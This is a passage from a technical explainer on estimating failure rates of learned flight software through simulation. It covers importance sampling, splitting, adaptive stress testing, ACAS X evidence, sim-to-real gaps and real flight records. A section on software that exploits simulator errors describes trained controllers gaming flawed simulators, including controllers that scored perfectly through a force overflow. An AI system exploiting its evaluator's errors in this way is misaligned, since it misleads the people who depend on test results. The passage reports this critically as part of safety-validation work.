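Splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of stages, each of them fairly common. For a collision with the ground, the stages could be ever smaller clearances above the terrain. Testers run a batch of flights and keep those that reach the first stage. They start new runs from these, with fresh random disturbances, keep the ones that reach the second stage, and continue until some runs end in a failure. If *F*₁ to *F*ₘ are the stages and *F*ₘ is the failure itself, its probability is

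$$P(F_m)=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m\mid F_{m-1})$$

Seven stages with a probability of 0.1 each give one in ten million. With *N* runs at a stage, the squared relative error of that stage's estimate is

$$\frac{1-0.1}{0.1\,N}=\frac{9}{N}$$

If the stages are independent, these squared errors approximately add, so the total is 63/*N*. An overall error of 10 percent means a squared error of 0.01, which requires 6,300 runs per stage, or 44,100 in all. The next table shows the same calculation for other probabilities.

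| Failure probability per flight | Random flights for 10% error | Runs with ideal splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 22,500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion | 44,100 |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 72,900 |

If the failure were a hundred times rarer, random testing would need a hundred times as many flights, while the splitting test would need only two more stages. At Centaur's pace, even 44,100 complete flights would take less than eight hours.

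Real tests need more runs than this, because runs that branch from the same parent resemble each other and provide less information than independent runs. Each run can also require a lot of computation when the simulator is accurate. *Adaptive multilevel subset simulation with selective refinement* (2022) addresses this with a version of splitting that can change the simulation's resolution along the way.

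Splitting also requires a measurement that shows a failure approaching. *Rare-Event Chance-Constrained Flight Control Optimization Using Surrogate-Based Subset Simulation* (2020) lowers a threshold on a performance measure in stages until the threshold reaches zero, where the flight controller fails. This suits an aircraft that gradually loses height. It would not help with a program that mishandles 29 February, because a flight on 28 February is no closer to failing than a flight in June.

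### Surrogate models

If one run takes an hour, even 44,100 runs may be too many. Testers can then fit a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that uses the runs so far to predict whether the software will fail in untested conditions. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. An algorithm uses the surrogate to choose the next run, then refits the model with the result.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, used this method on a neural network that finds the runway in camera images. Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft, had built the network for automatic landing. The team generated images in the flight simulator X-Plane and varied the distance to the runway and the angle of the approach path. In each round, the algorithm chose three runs:

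- one where the surrogate was most uncertain;
- one near the predicted boundary between success and failure;
- one inside a predicted failure region, in conditions likely to occur in service.

In the targeted search, the network missed the runway in 571 of 999 runs. Weighting the runs by how likely their conditions are in operation gave an estimated failure probability of 0.58 percent. At that rate, random sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of runs. The estimate stabilized after just over 400 runs.

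The way the algorithm chooses its runs greatly affects its error. Moss and colleagues limited it to 90 runs on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions. When it only refined boundaries, the average error was 94 percent, because it tended to concentrate on a single region. When it used all three rules, the error was under 4 percent.

In 2023 Xwing was using the method to supplement the usual DO-178C procedures in its FAA certification work. This is one of the few cases in which rare-event estimation has supported the approval of a learned component, but the analysis covered only two inputs. Weather, time of day, roll angle and choice of airport would add more. The team calculated the final estimate on a grid of 500 by 500 points, and an equally fine grid for ten inputs would have about 10²⁷ points.

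For harder problems, testers can combine the methods. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a surrogate to guide where importance sampling draws its samples. If the estimate itself comes from weighted runs of the full simulator, an error in the surrogate mostly increases the number of runs needed, as long as the sampling still reaches every failure region.

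### Adaptive stress testing

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the likeliest failure and estimating the probability of failure. An engineer who only wants to find and repair faults can make the simulated world as hostile as necessary without calculating weights, but the share of runs that fail then can't be used to estimate the risk in service. In a NASA talk, *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) also warn that probabilities may mislead if testers speed up the process that produces failures.

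Adaptive stress testing searches for the likeliest path to an accident. A learning algorithm controls everything in the simulation that would otherwise be random, such as gusts, sensor errors and the movements of other aircraft. It uses reinforcement learning, as the training of many flight controllers does, but it earns its reward by making the software fail. In the version that Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe, the reward is

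$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in an accident}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

Here *R*<sub>E</sub> is a fixed bonus, *d* is how far the run stayed from an accident, and *p*(*x* | *s*) is how likely disturbance *x* is when the simulation is in state *s*. The algorithm uses *d* to track whether it is getting closer to an accident. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so among the paths that end in an accident, the most likely one gets the highest reward. Without the probability term, the algorithm could make another aircraft swerve into the path of the first one at the last second, which would reveal little about the software.

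The algorithm can work without access to the internal workings of the flight software or the simulator. Lee and colleagues let it choose only the seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the same seeds recreates a situation exactly, so the algorithm can return to a promising one and try different continuations.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing to a commercial self-driving truck system, along with a newer sampling method based on diffusion models, the type of model often used to generate images. Both methods found failures where random testing found none. The researchers then looked for patterns of sensor noise common to the failures, which could help engineers find causes instead of fixing crashes one at a time.

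### The evidence for ACAS X

Aviation regulators have already approved one system, ACAS X, with the help of large numbers of simulated emergencies. It is the successor to TCAS, which large airliners carry to detect nearby aircraft and tell the crew to climb or descend if a collision threatens. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that programmers wrote TCAS as a large set of rules, whereas ACAS X looks up its advice in a table of numbers that a computer calculated in advance. The computer worked backwards from possible collisions, using a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. The penalty was large for a collision and small for an unnecessary alert.

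No engineer chose the individual numbers in the table, so it raises a problem for approval similar to that of a trained neural network. The table isn't itself a trained network, but researchers have compressed versions of it into networks and proved some of those networks' properties.

To test the system, researchers needed realistic encounters, meaning situations in which two aircraft come close to each other. The FAA requires safety studies that combine flight tests with simulated encounters, according to *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (2008). MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US government, built models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Its researchers found encounters in the tracks, recorded variables such as altitude, speed, turn rate and climb rate, and fitted two linked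 probability models to the data. One generates the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and the other generates what they do from moment to moment. The models preserve relationships between variables, such as that aircraft tend to fly faster at higher altitudes.

Starting each run with two aircraft already converging is a simple form of targeting. Katz and colleagues put the mid-air collision rate for jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours, so observing 100 collisions in random flights would take about 65 billion simulated hours. A run that starts with the aircraft converging only has to cover the encounter, which lasts about a minute.

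For an earlier update to TCAS, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) generated 500,000 simulated encounters. The ACAS X studies used far more. Lee and colleagues count near mid-air collisions in three sets of encounters. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Encounter set | Simulated encounters | Near-collisions per 10,000 with TCAS | Near-collisions per 10,000 with ACAS X |
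|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM, the Lincoln Laboratory radar model | 5.96 million | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 |

At a minute each, these encounters total about 1.35 million simulated hours. ACAS X did better than TCAS in every set, by 17 to 54 percent. If all encounters in the first set count equally, it contains about 1,040 near-collisions with ACAS X, which gives a sampling error of about 3 percent. Yet the rate for the same version of ACAS X is over a hundred times higher in the third set. The choice of encounters therefore affects the measured rate far more than chance does, and the comparison between the two systems is more trustworthy than either system's rate.

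Lee and colleagues ran adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X. They started 100 searches from different two-aircraft encounters and allowed each search 2,000 simulated runs. Eighteen searches found a near-collision. In a separate comparison on a laptop, random sampling found none in the same computing time as adaptive stress testing. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to react, so the aircraft told to climb began its climb from below the other.

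Searches with three aircraft found near-collisions in 25 of 100 cases. Some of these exposed a weakness in how the aircraft coordinate. The aircraft exchange messages in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and gave their crews the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers of both TCAS and ACAS X already knew about this problem and were working on it.

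The team also searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other didn't. From 2,700 starting situations, it found 28 near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and 39 that happened only with TCAS. Like the random simulations, these counts indicate that ACAS X is safer, but they don't measure how much safer, because they also depend on how easily the algorithm finds each system's failures. A search that finds nothing is also inconclusive, because the algorithm may have missed a failure.

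The ACAS X team flew 279 scripted encounters in two test campaigns to check and update the simulation tools, hear what pilots thought of the alerts and find faults. These were far too few encounters to measure a collision rate. Pilots then flew the system across the United States for nine months in airline-style operation. Those flights showed that the traffic alerts needed changes and that the software that tracks other aircraft needed adjustment, even though the developers had already spent 15 months tuning the logic in simulation.

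A committee of regulators, manufacturers, pilots, controllers and airlines reviewed the results as the design of ACAS X developed, and other groups evaluated the system independently. RTCA accepted ACAS X as the new standard in September 2018. The current edition of the standard, DO-385A, includes the decision logic.

ACAS X is an encouraging precedent for using simulation as evidence, but its task is unusually narrow. Its vertical logic describes an encounter with five variables, and pilots carry out its advice. ACAS X is also the last of several layers of protection, after airspace design and air traffic control, and its developers could compare it with a system that had been in service for decades. Software that flies a whole airliner needs many more variables to describe its situation and has no automated predecessor to compare it with.

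### Wrong weights

A targeted estimate is accurate only if the operational profile behind its weights is accurate. Suppose the weights assume strong crosswinds on one landing in 500, but they actually occur on one in 100. The landing program will then fail once in 10,000 landings, while the weighted test will still give an estimate of one in 50,000. Extra runs will make testers more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

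A small error in a profile can greatly change how often it predicts rare conditions. For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues assumed that approach angles vary around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under that assumption, about one approach in 32,000 is steeper than 5 degrees. With a standard deviation of 0.6, it would be about one in 2,300. They acknowledge that the estimated failure probability depends largely on this choice and recommend basing the profile on recorded flights.

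Random simulation has the same weakness because it draws its flights from the same profile. But importance sampling can produce an estimate such as one in a billion from a modest number of runs, long before there are enough records to show how often such unusual combinations occur. For example, nine months of radar data cannot establish the frequency of an encounter that happens once a century.

The profile also has to include how people behave. The simulated pilots in Lee and colleagues' study always followed the advice after a fixed delay. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed the air traffic controller's instruction instead of the conflicting advice from TCAS.

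### Failures that the search never reaches

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if the test can produce every possible failure. Even then, a single test can be badly wrong if it produces some failures too rarely. Suppose a fault causes an accident on one flight in a million, but the targeted test reaches it only once in a hundred million runs. Of every 2,000 tests with 50,000 runs each, about 1,999 will miss the fault. The remaining one will hit it, give it a weight of 100 and overestimate its probability by a factor of 2,000. The average over all the tests is correct, but a developer who runs only one will almost certainly miss the fault.

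Delecki and colleagues saw this happen with an older method on a simple pendulum-balancing problem. The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, but the method learned to produce falls in only one direction. Its estimates were 54 percent too low on average, and they varied so little between ten repetitions that they looked reliable. On the aircraft collision problem, the same method generated mostly intruders from below and too few from above.

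Testers can reduce the danger by drawing some flights at random from the operational profile. If these make up a tenth of the test, no flight can have a weight above 10. This prevents extreme overestimates, but the test still needs enough random flights to hit a rare fault.

Learned flight software may be especially hard to search because many search methods assume that failures lie close together, and its failures need not. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) explains that adaptive random testing, which spreads tests out to cover more ground, relies on failures forming connected regions. The paper proposes starting with the conditions that engineers consider most difficult, while still spreading tests over the rest, and raises the concern that the hardest tasks alone may not be enough. Surrogate models rely on a similar assumption because they predict each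 result from nearby runs. If the 999 runs of the runway detector had formed an even grid, neighbouring points would have been about 0.2 degrees and 750 feet apart, and a smaller pocket of failures between them could have been missed.

A thousand rare failure conditions, each causing an accident on one flight in ten billion, would together cause an accident on one flight in ten million. A targeted search would have to find most of them to give a good estimate of the accident rate. Random simulated flights measure their combined probability directly, regardless of how many there are or where they occur.

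A developer therefore can't use a targeted search alone to show that no important failures remain. To be 95 percent confident that all undiscovered kinds of failure together occur less than once in ten million flights, testers need about 30 million random flights in which no new kind appears. At Centaur's pace, that would take about seven months. Running the targeted search first makes sense because it can expose many faults within hours. If the developer then retrains the network to remove them, the random flights have to use the retrained version.

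## How much does a simulated hour prove about a real flight?

Random flights and targeted searches both measure how often learned flight software fails in the simulator, but an authority needs to know how often it will fail in the aircraft. To see how far apart the two rates can be, imagine flying every flight twice with the same software, weather, traffic and faults, once for real and once in simulation. If the real flight crashes, either the simulated flight crashes too or the simulator got something wrong that mattered. Therefore

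$$P(\text{real crash})\le P(\text{simulated crash})+P(\text{relevant mismatch})$$

where a relevant mismatch is a difference between the two flights large enough that it could turn a safe flight into a crash.

More simulated flights help only with the first term. About 17 million simulated flights without a crash would show that the software crashes in the simulator less than once in 5.6 million flights, the recent airline rate. Estimating the second term requires comparisons with real flights. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 real flights that follow the operational profile, recreates each one in the simulator and finds no relevant mismatch. By the 3/*r* rule, the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 3 flights in 1,000 have a relevant mismatch.

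Adding the two terms gives a limit of about 0.0030002 crashes per flight, or one in 333, about 17,000 times the airline rate. A thousand times as many simulated flights would lower that limit by less than one part in 10,000, because every run repeats the simulator's errors. An error such as brakes that are 10 percent too strong would affect all 17 million simulated landings.

The limit assumes that every flight with a relevant mismatch crashes. If only one in 1,000 did, the limit would fall to 3 crashes per million flights, still 17 times the airline rate, and the developer would need evidence for the one in 1,000. Comparing simulated flights with real ones would, on its own, take 17 million real flights to bring the second term down to the airline rate, and those flights would prove the claim without a simulator. Simulated hours are therefore evidence about real flights only to the extent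 that there are other reasons to trust the simulator, such as well-tested physics.

Safety-critical comparisons between simulated and real behaviour can also measure a distance instead of giving a yes-or-no judgement. The method in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) uses randomly chosen starting states and commands, and records the largest difference between what the real system does and what the simulator predicts. After *N* comparisons, we can say with confidence 1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*N*</sup> that at most a fraction *ε* of cases would show a larger difference. A developer can then subtract the recorded difference from the simulated safety margins, so that a simulated flight that clears a ridge by less than this distance counts as a crash.

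A simulator may be excellent in cruise and poor near a stall, so one distance for the whole flight is too coarse. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a limit that varies with the system's state and the command it receives. Each state variable has its own limit, and each limit has some chance of being wrong. With twelve variables and a 1 percent chance for each, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 12 percent.

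Small errors also accumulate during a flight. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) derives a limit on how far a controller trained in simulation can fall short of the best possible one in reality. Part of that limit shrinks as training improves, but the rest, 4*H*²*ε*, stays the same however many simulated runs the developer makes. Here *H* is the number of steps in the task and *ε* is the simulator's error per step. A simpler calculation applies to crashes. A ten-minute approach with ten commands a second has 6,000 steps, so a simulator that goes wrong at one step in a million could go wrong on up to 0.6 percent of approaches.

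### Where simulators and aircraft differ

In normal flight, lift rises almost in proportion to the angle at which the wing meets the air, and manufacturers measure this relationship carefully. Stalls are harder to simulate. Near a stall, the airflow separates from the wing, one wing may drop before the other, and what happens depends on how quickly the aircraft approached the stall. Test pilots stall every new type of airliner, but they do it at a safe height and recover promptly, so data on deeper stalls is scarce. US airlines didn't have to train pilots in full stalls until 2019, and many simulators needed new aerodynamic models first. Damage is even harder to simulate, because manufacturers don't fly airliners with part of the tail missing to measure the effect. Engineers rely on wind tunnels and calculation instead, and the damage varies from one accident to another.

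Simulated camera images can be inaccurate in other ways. In a 2023 talk, Durand, then head of perception at Xwing, described using simulation for cases that are hard to arrange in reality, such as a steep approach in bad weather with a low sun in the camera's view. These cases are probably also the hardest to simulate accurately. The software may leave out raindrops on the lens or worn runway paint, and a network may learn to rely on a texture that exists only in generated images.

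Simulators usually produce turbulence from statistical formulas, which describe ordinary rough air better than the wind behind a hill or below a thunderstorm. Real flights provide little data for correcting these formulas in the worst weather because operators avoid it. Ryan (2026) reports in *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* that an automated Cessna Caravan, a small single-engine cargo aircraft, changed its route around thunderstorms while crossing the United States. That was the right decision, but it meant the flight gave Joby no data on how the system would fly inside one.

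A simulator can also get the timing wrong. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) trained a small interceptor on data arriving 40 to 50 times a second, but early test flights supplied it only 10 to 20 times a second. When the interceptor missed a real moving target, the researchers couldn't tell whether the controller or the perception system was at fault. They replaced the target with a virtual one, and the controller then flew much as it had in simulation, except at the end. Simulated runs, including those used for training, stopped when the interceptor reached the target. Real flights continued past that point, and in three of six engagements with a stationary target the controller manoeuvred aggressively to get the target back into view. No number of these simulated runs could have revealed that manoeuvre.

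Other people are the hardest part of a flight to simulate. Engineers can copy their behaviour from recorded traffic, but recordings made before the learned software enters service don't include people's reactions to it. A controller may give an automated aircraft more room than usual, and a nearby pilot may misread a manoeuvre that is legal but that no human would make.

### Software that exploits simulator errors

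Training can exploit a simulator's errors. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the most reward, so if the simulator overestimates how well some behaviour works, the controller will tend to learn that behaviour. Suppose 100 escape manoeuvres are equally good in reality, but the simulator overestimates or underestimates the performance of each, with a typical error of 4 percent. Training picks the one that looks best in the simulator, and on average that manoeuvre will look about 10 percent better than it is.

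The Swedish software researcher Robert Feldt described an extreme example in 1998. He used an evolutionary algorithm, which also keeps whatever scores well, to design a controller for the cables that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. Some of the controllers braked so hard that the calculated force exceeded the largest number the program could store and wrapped round to zero. The simulator recorded a very gentle stop and gave them nearly perfect scores, although the real force would have wrecked the aircraft.

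Holding back fresh scenarios for the test doesn't solve this problem, because the simulator's error is in every scenario. Feldt's controllers could have passed a million test landings, and each one would have increased the tester's confidence. A second simulator, written by other engineers, is a better check, since a trick that depends on one program's mistake will usually fail in the other. But if both simulators use the same wind-tunnel data, they share its errors, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

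Developers can also vary the simulator during training so that the software can't rely on any one version of it. The US Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin did this in 2025 in a project called Have Remy, which trained software to dodge missiles in a modified F-16. According to Aerospace America, they trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomised dynamics, then moved the best through progressively more accurate simulators before flying them. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the hope is that the real aircraft falls within the variations. This protects against errors in quantities that developers thought to vary. If every version leaves out ice on the wings, randomising the rest will not prepare the software for it.

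In one of the Have Remy flights, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down to turn left, leaving the two crew members floating in their seats. The aircraft handled the manoeuvre, and nothing suggests that the agent was exploiting a simulator error. However, engineers probably have the least flight data for manoeuvres that pilots avoid. Software that often flies them will spend more of its time where the simulator is least reliable, and an accuracy check based on human flying will miss this.

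### Hours that repeat each other

Even in a perfect simulator, a million simulated hours may contain much less than a million hours of evidence. Test teams often write a limited set of scenarios and run many variations of each, changing the wind by a few knots or moving another aircraft by a few seconds. Software that copes with one variation will probably cope with the next, so the results are correlated. If *N* is the number of hours, *m* the number of one-hour variations per scenario and *ρ* the correlation between the results of two variations of the same scenario, the test is worth

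$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent hours. The denominator is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of the average result. Each hour contributes its own variance, plus a share *ρ* for each of the *m* − 1 other hours from the same scenario.

The next table uses a correlation of 0.1, which is quite weak.

| Scenarios | Variations of each | Simulated hours | Worth in independent hours |
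|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1 million | 526,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 million | 1 million |

However many variations the testers run, 1,000 scenarios can't be worth more than 1,000/*ρ*, or 10,000 hours. The 999 million extra hours in the second row add the equivalent of only about 90 hours. A developer who ran ten variations of each scenario would need 7.6 million scenarios, or 76 million simulated hours, to get the equivalent of the 40 million hours needed to match the human accident rate.

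The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a guide for a test without failures. The correlation is also hard to measure when failures are rare. If a fault causes a crash in every variation of a scenario or in none, *ρ* is 1 and the million hours in the first row count as 1,000. Testers can avoid this correlation in simulation by drawing each flight independently from the operational profile. They can't do that with real flights, because a hundred flights in one month from one airport share an aircraft, a season and much of their weather.

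### Simulators qualified for training pilots

Regulators already let pilots who are moving to a new type of airliner do all their training in a simulator. Their first flight in the real aircraft can then carry passengers, with a training captain in the other seat. ozgurural, an engineer who builds flight simulators, thinks they could be used to approve software too. In *Flight Simulators Are Becoming the AI Proving Ground*, the engineer calls a simulator qualified to Level D, the highest level, "a legally certified digital twin" and argues that regulators need to trust only the simulator, which they already do. The engineer imagines a network landing a crippled airliner in a crosswind 10,000 times in a row. That result would put an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the network's failure rate in that simulator.

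To qualify a simulator, its operator uses it to repeat manoeuvres that a real aircraft has flown and compares the two recordings. Pilots from the aviation authority also fly it and judge how it handles. Qualification is slow. AAM International's *Joby & CAE Deliver Advanced Flight Simulators* (2026) reports that Joby and the simulator maker CAE began the process for Joby's electric air taxi in 2022. Their simulators have a 300-degree view, vibrate, and model the wind around structures on the ground.

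EASA is replacing the system of levels. The European Commission adopted the legal basis, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026), in April 2026, and EASA (2026) announced the new framework in July. According to Halldale Group's *No Level D*, the framework describes each simulator by 14 features. Seven concern the aircraft, such as its controls and systems, three concern the world outside, and the other four are vision, motion, vibration and sound. Each feature gets one of four grades: none, generic, representative or specific. The grades also apply to the data used to build and check the simulation. From 30 April 2028, new certificates will list these grades instead of a level, and training organisations will choose a simulator by the features each training task needs.

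This would be more informative for software testing than "Level D", because an assessor could see which parts of the simulator are based on data from the actual aircraft type. But EASA designed the features around what people need for training. Motion and vibration systems are useless to a network that reads numbers from a data bus. A scheme for testing networks would have to grade things a trainee never notices, such as the noise in each sensor, the delay of each message and how a camera responds to glare.

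Pilots also tolerate simulator errors that a network may not. Under the standards in use before the overhaul, a simulator could pass the comparison for a normal landing with an error of 3 knots in speed and 1.5 degrees in pitch. A pilot who meets a difference that small in the real aircraft feels it and adjusts, using experience from other aircraft. The small altitude-holding network corrected a 100-foot error with a command of 1.18 degrees, which is less than the pitch tolerance. Whether a network would adjust as well as a pilot depends on its training, which the simulator's certificate does not cover.

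Level D machines, like hardware-in-the-loop rigs, run in real time, so they can't supply tens of millions of hours. A developer would have to run copies of the flight model on ordinary computers and show that the copies behave like the qualified machine.

### Correcting simulated results with real flights

Real flights can do more than approve or reject a simulator. If a developer simulates each real flight as well, the pairs show how far the simulator is off, and the developer can correct the results of many other simulated flights. The usual technique is called control variates. Let *F* be a real result, such as the distance between the touchdown point and the aim point, and *G* the simulated result for the same landing. With *n* pairs and *k* further simulated landings, the estimate of the real average is

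$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

where *β* controls how much weight the simulator gets. If *β* is 1 and every simulated landing is 30 metres too long, the first sum removes those 30 metres. A constant error therefore does no harm. What matters is whether real and simulated results rise and fall together. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best *β* the variance of the estimate is

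$$\frac{\text{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2\right)$$

where *ρ* is now the correlation between the real and simulated results. With unlimited simulation, the developer still needs a share 1 − *ρ*² of the real runs. That is 1 percent if the correlation is 0.995, 19 percent if it is 0.9, and 75 percent if it is 0.5.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a self-driving car, using a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recorded drives. They had 138 real episodes at intersections, each with a simulated twin, and 781 more simulated ones. The closest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995 between simulation and reality, and the simulated episodes cut the variance of the estimate by 83 percent. Matching that precision without simulation would have taken 807 real episodes. The method helped much less with a walking robot trained by reinforcement learning. The correlation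 between its speed errors in simulation and in reality was 0.07, so the simulated runs cut the variance by less than 1 percent. The team then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one, which cut the variance by only about 6 percent.

These savings apply to averages of quantities that vary from run to run, but not to crash rates. If none of 1,000 real flights crashes, the developer can't calculate how well simulated crashes predict real ones. Luo and colleagues therefore exclude rare failures from their method.

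Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, propose a method that gives a valid result however bad the simulators are. For every possible failure rate *μ*, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that *μ* is wrong. Before each real test, a set of simulators suggests the stake *λ*. The result then multiplies the gambler's money by

$$1+\lambda(y-\mu)$$

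where *y* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If *μ* is the true rate, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method rules out any rate at which that happens. Poor simulators lead to poor bets, which waste tests without making the conclusion false. The method also shifts its trust towards the simulators that predict the real results best. In experiments with artificial data and real robots, its confidence intervals were about 52 percent narrower than those of existing methods, and 32 percent narrower with 30 tests or fewer.

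If no flight fails, however, a simulator doesn't reduce the number of real flights needed. The stake can't go below −1/(1 − *μ*), because a failure would then put the gambler in debt. A success can therefore multiply the money by at most 1/(1 − *μ*). Reaching 20 units takes at least ln(20)/*μ* successes, or about 3/*μ*, the same as without a simulator. Even with perfect simulators, the developer would need 17 million real flights to show that the software matches the airline rate.

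To claim more than real flights alone can show, a developer has to assume something about the simulator. Chen and Weng describe an earlier method, by Vincent and colleagues, that assumes a limit on how much simulated and real results differ and adds that limit to the simulated result. The answer is correct if the assumed limit is correct, and for an aircraft near a stall, the developer would have to justify that limit on physical grounds.

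Simulation can still help developers choose which real flights to make. The method in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses control variates, which combine a few real results with many from a cheaper stand-in, to predict failures near each candidate scenario. Similarly, Durand suggested using simulation to find the boundary between success and failure for Xwing's runway detector, then flying some of the points on that boundary to check it. A real flight near the predicted boundary is a much harder test of the simulator than another flight down the middle of the approach path.

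### Real flights so far

The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test learned software, has the longest public record of such software directly controlling a fighter. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports more than 17 hours for the first flights. DARPA (2023), the US military's research agency, names four organisations that flew different algorithms in that campaign, so the hours probably don't all belong to one piece of software. Later flights are also hard to add together, because the teams made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to ASDNews' *USAF Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-piloted X-62A VISTA* (2024).

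Have Remy shows the imbalance between simulation and flight most clearly. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports billions of simulated missions in training and just over 100 test points in the air. Aerospace America puts the flying at about half a dozen flights, shared by at least five agents. Even in those flights, the missiles were simulated. Lockheed Martin considers the transfer to real flight robust and says its engineers could recreate the aircraft's behaviour in the simulator afterwards. That helps them find faults, but if they adjust the simulator to match a flight, that flight can't count as evidence that the simulator predicts real behaviour.

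*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the X-62A had not yet used real sensors or faced uncooperative opponents. In April 2026, software on the aircraft used an infrared sensor to find and intercept a T-38 jet, making 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory calls it "critical" to fly simulator-trained agents to check how live flight differs from simulation. The official also says that a safety system lets the team update an agent and fly it again within hours, which helps them learn about those differences faster.

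Civil programmes have flown more. Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) reports more than 400 flights and 800 automated hours for the Caravan that uses the system Joby bought from Xwing. On the 3,199-mile crossing in September, the safety pilot on board never touched the controls. Merlin, a Boston company, made 18 flights totalling over 66 hours in a cargo-route trial in Alaska, according to its report for the FAA (Merlin, 2023).

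The table shows the strongest claim each record could support with 95 percent confidence, assuming no failures and no changes to the software.

| Programme | Real flying | Strongest possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A, first campaign | 17 hours | Less than one failure in 6 hours |
| X-62A, Have Remy | 100 test points | Less than 3 failures in 100 points |
| X-62A, infrared intercepts | 27 intercepts | Less than one failure in 9 intercepts |
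| Merlin, Alaska | 66 hours | Less than one failure in 22 hours |
| Joby's Caravan | 800 hours | Less than one failure in 270 hours |

Joby's total is 1/50,000 of the 40 million hours that would match the airline accident rate, and little of it tests learned software. Durand said in 2023 that Xwing used machine learning only to detect objects, and that conventional algorithms limited what the detector's output could do. A remote pilot also supervises each flight, updates the flight plan and talks to air traffic control.

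More flight hours are coming, because another company, Reliable Robotics, has begun flying its own automated Caravan in a three-year programme that gathers data for the FAA (Daleo, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*, 2026). AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that New Zealand's aviation authority has accepted Merlin's test evidence for its flight control computer and automatic radio communication, one stage short of final compliance. If 50 automated aircraft each flew 1,000 hours a year for three years with the same software and no failures, that record would show a failure rate below one in 50,000 hours.

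## How many faults and emergencies would have to be tested?

Faults occur in a simulated flight only if someone has programmed them, so a simulator that models wings, weather and sensors accurately may still never include the fault that causes the software's first crash. A developer who wants to test learned flight software on more emergencies than pilots have ever met therefore needs a list of what can go wrong, and has to decide how many combinations to test.

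### Listing the failures

Engineers build the list in two ways. In a functional hazard assessment, they take each function of a system, such as measuring airspeed, and work out what would happen to the aircraft if that function were lost or gave wrong results. They then draw fault trees, which trace each dangerous outcome back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they list the ways each component can fail and work out how each failure would affect the equipment.

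The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), an Australian accident investigation, describes one such analysis. The Airbus A330 carries three air data units, which measure speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The units' manufacturer divided each circuit into its smallest working groups, took component failure rates from an industry handbook, and used service experience to estimate how often each type of failure would occur. For the main processor, it calculated 6.34 detected failures and 0.10 undetected ones per million flight hours. Airbus also wanted rates for ten kinds of error, such as frozen, drifting or delayed values, on each of 53 outputs, which made 530 entries for one type of unit.

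These lists depend heavily on who writes them. NASA research cited by the ATSB found that different safety engineers often produce substantially different fault trees for the same system. A failure modes analysis also usually considers one failure at a time, so it is little help with combinations of failures.

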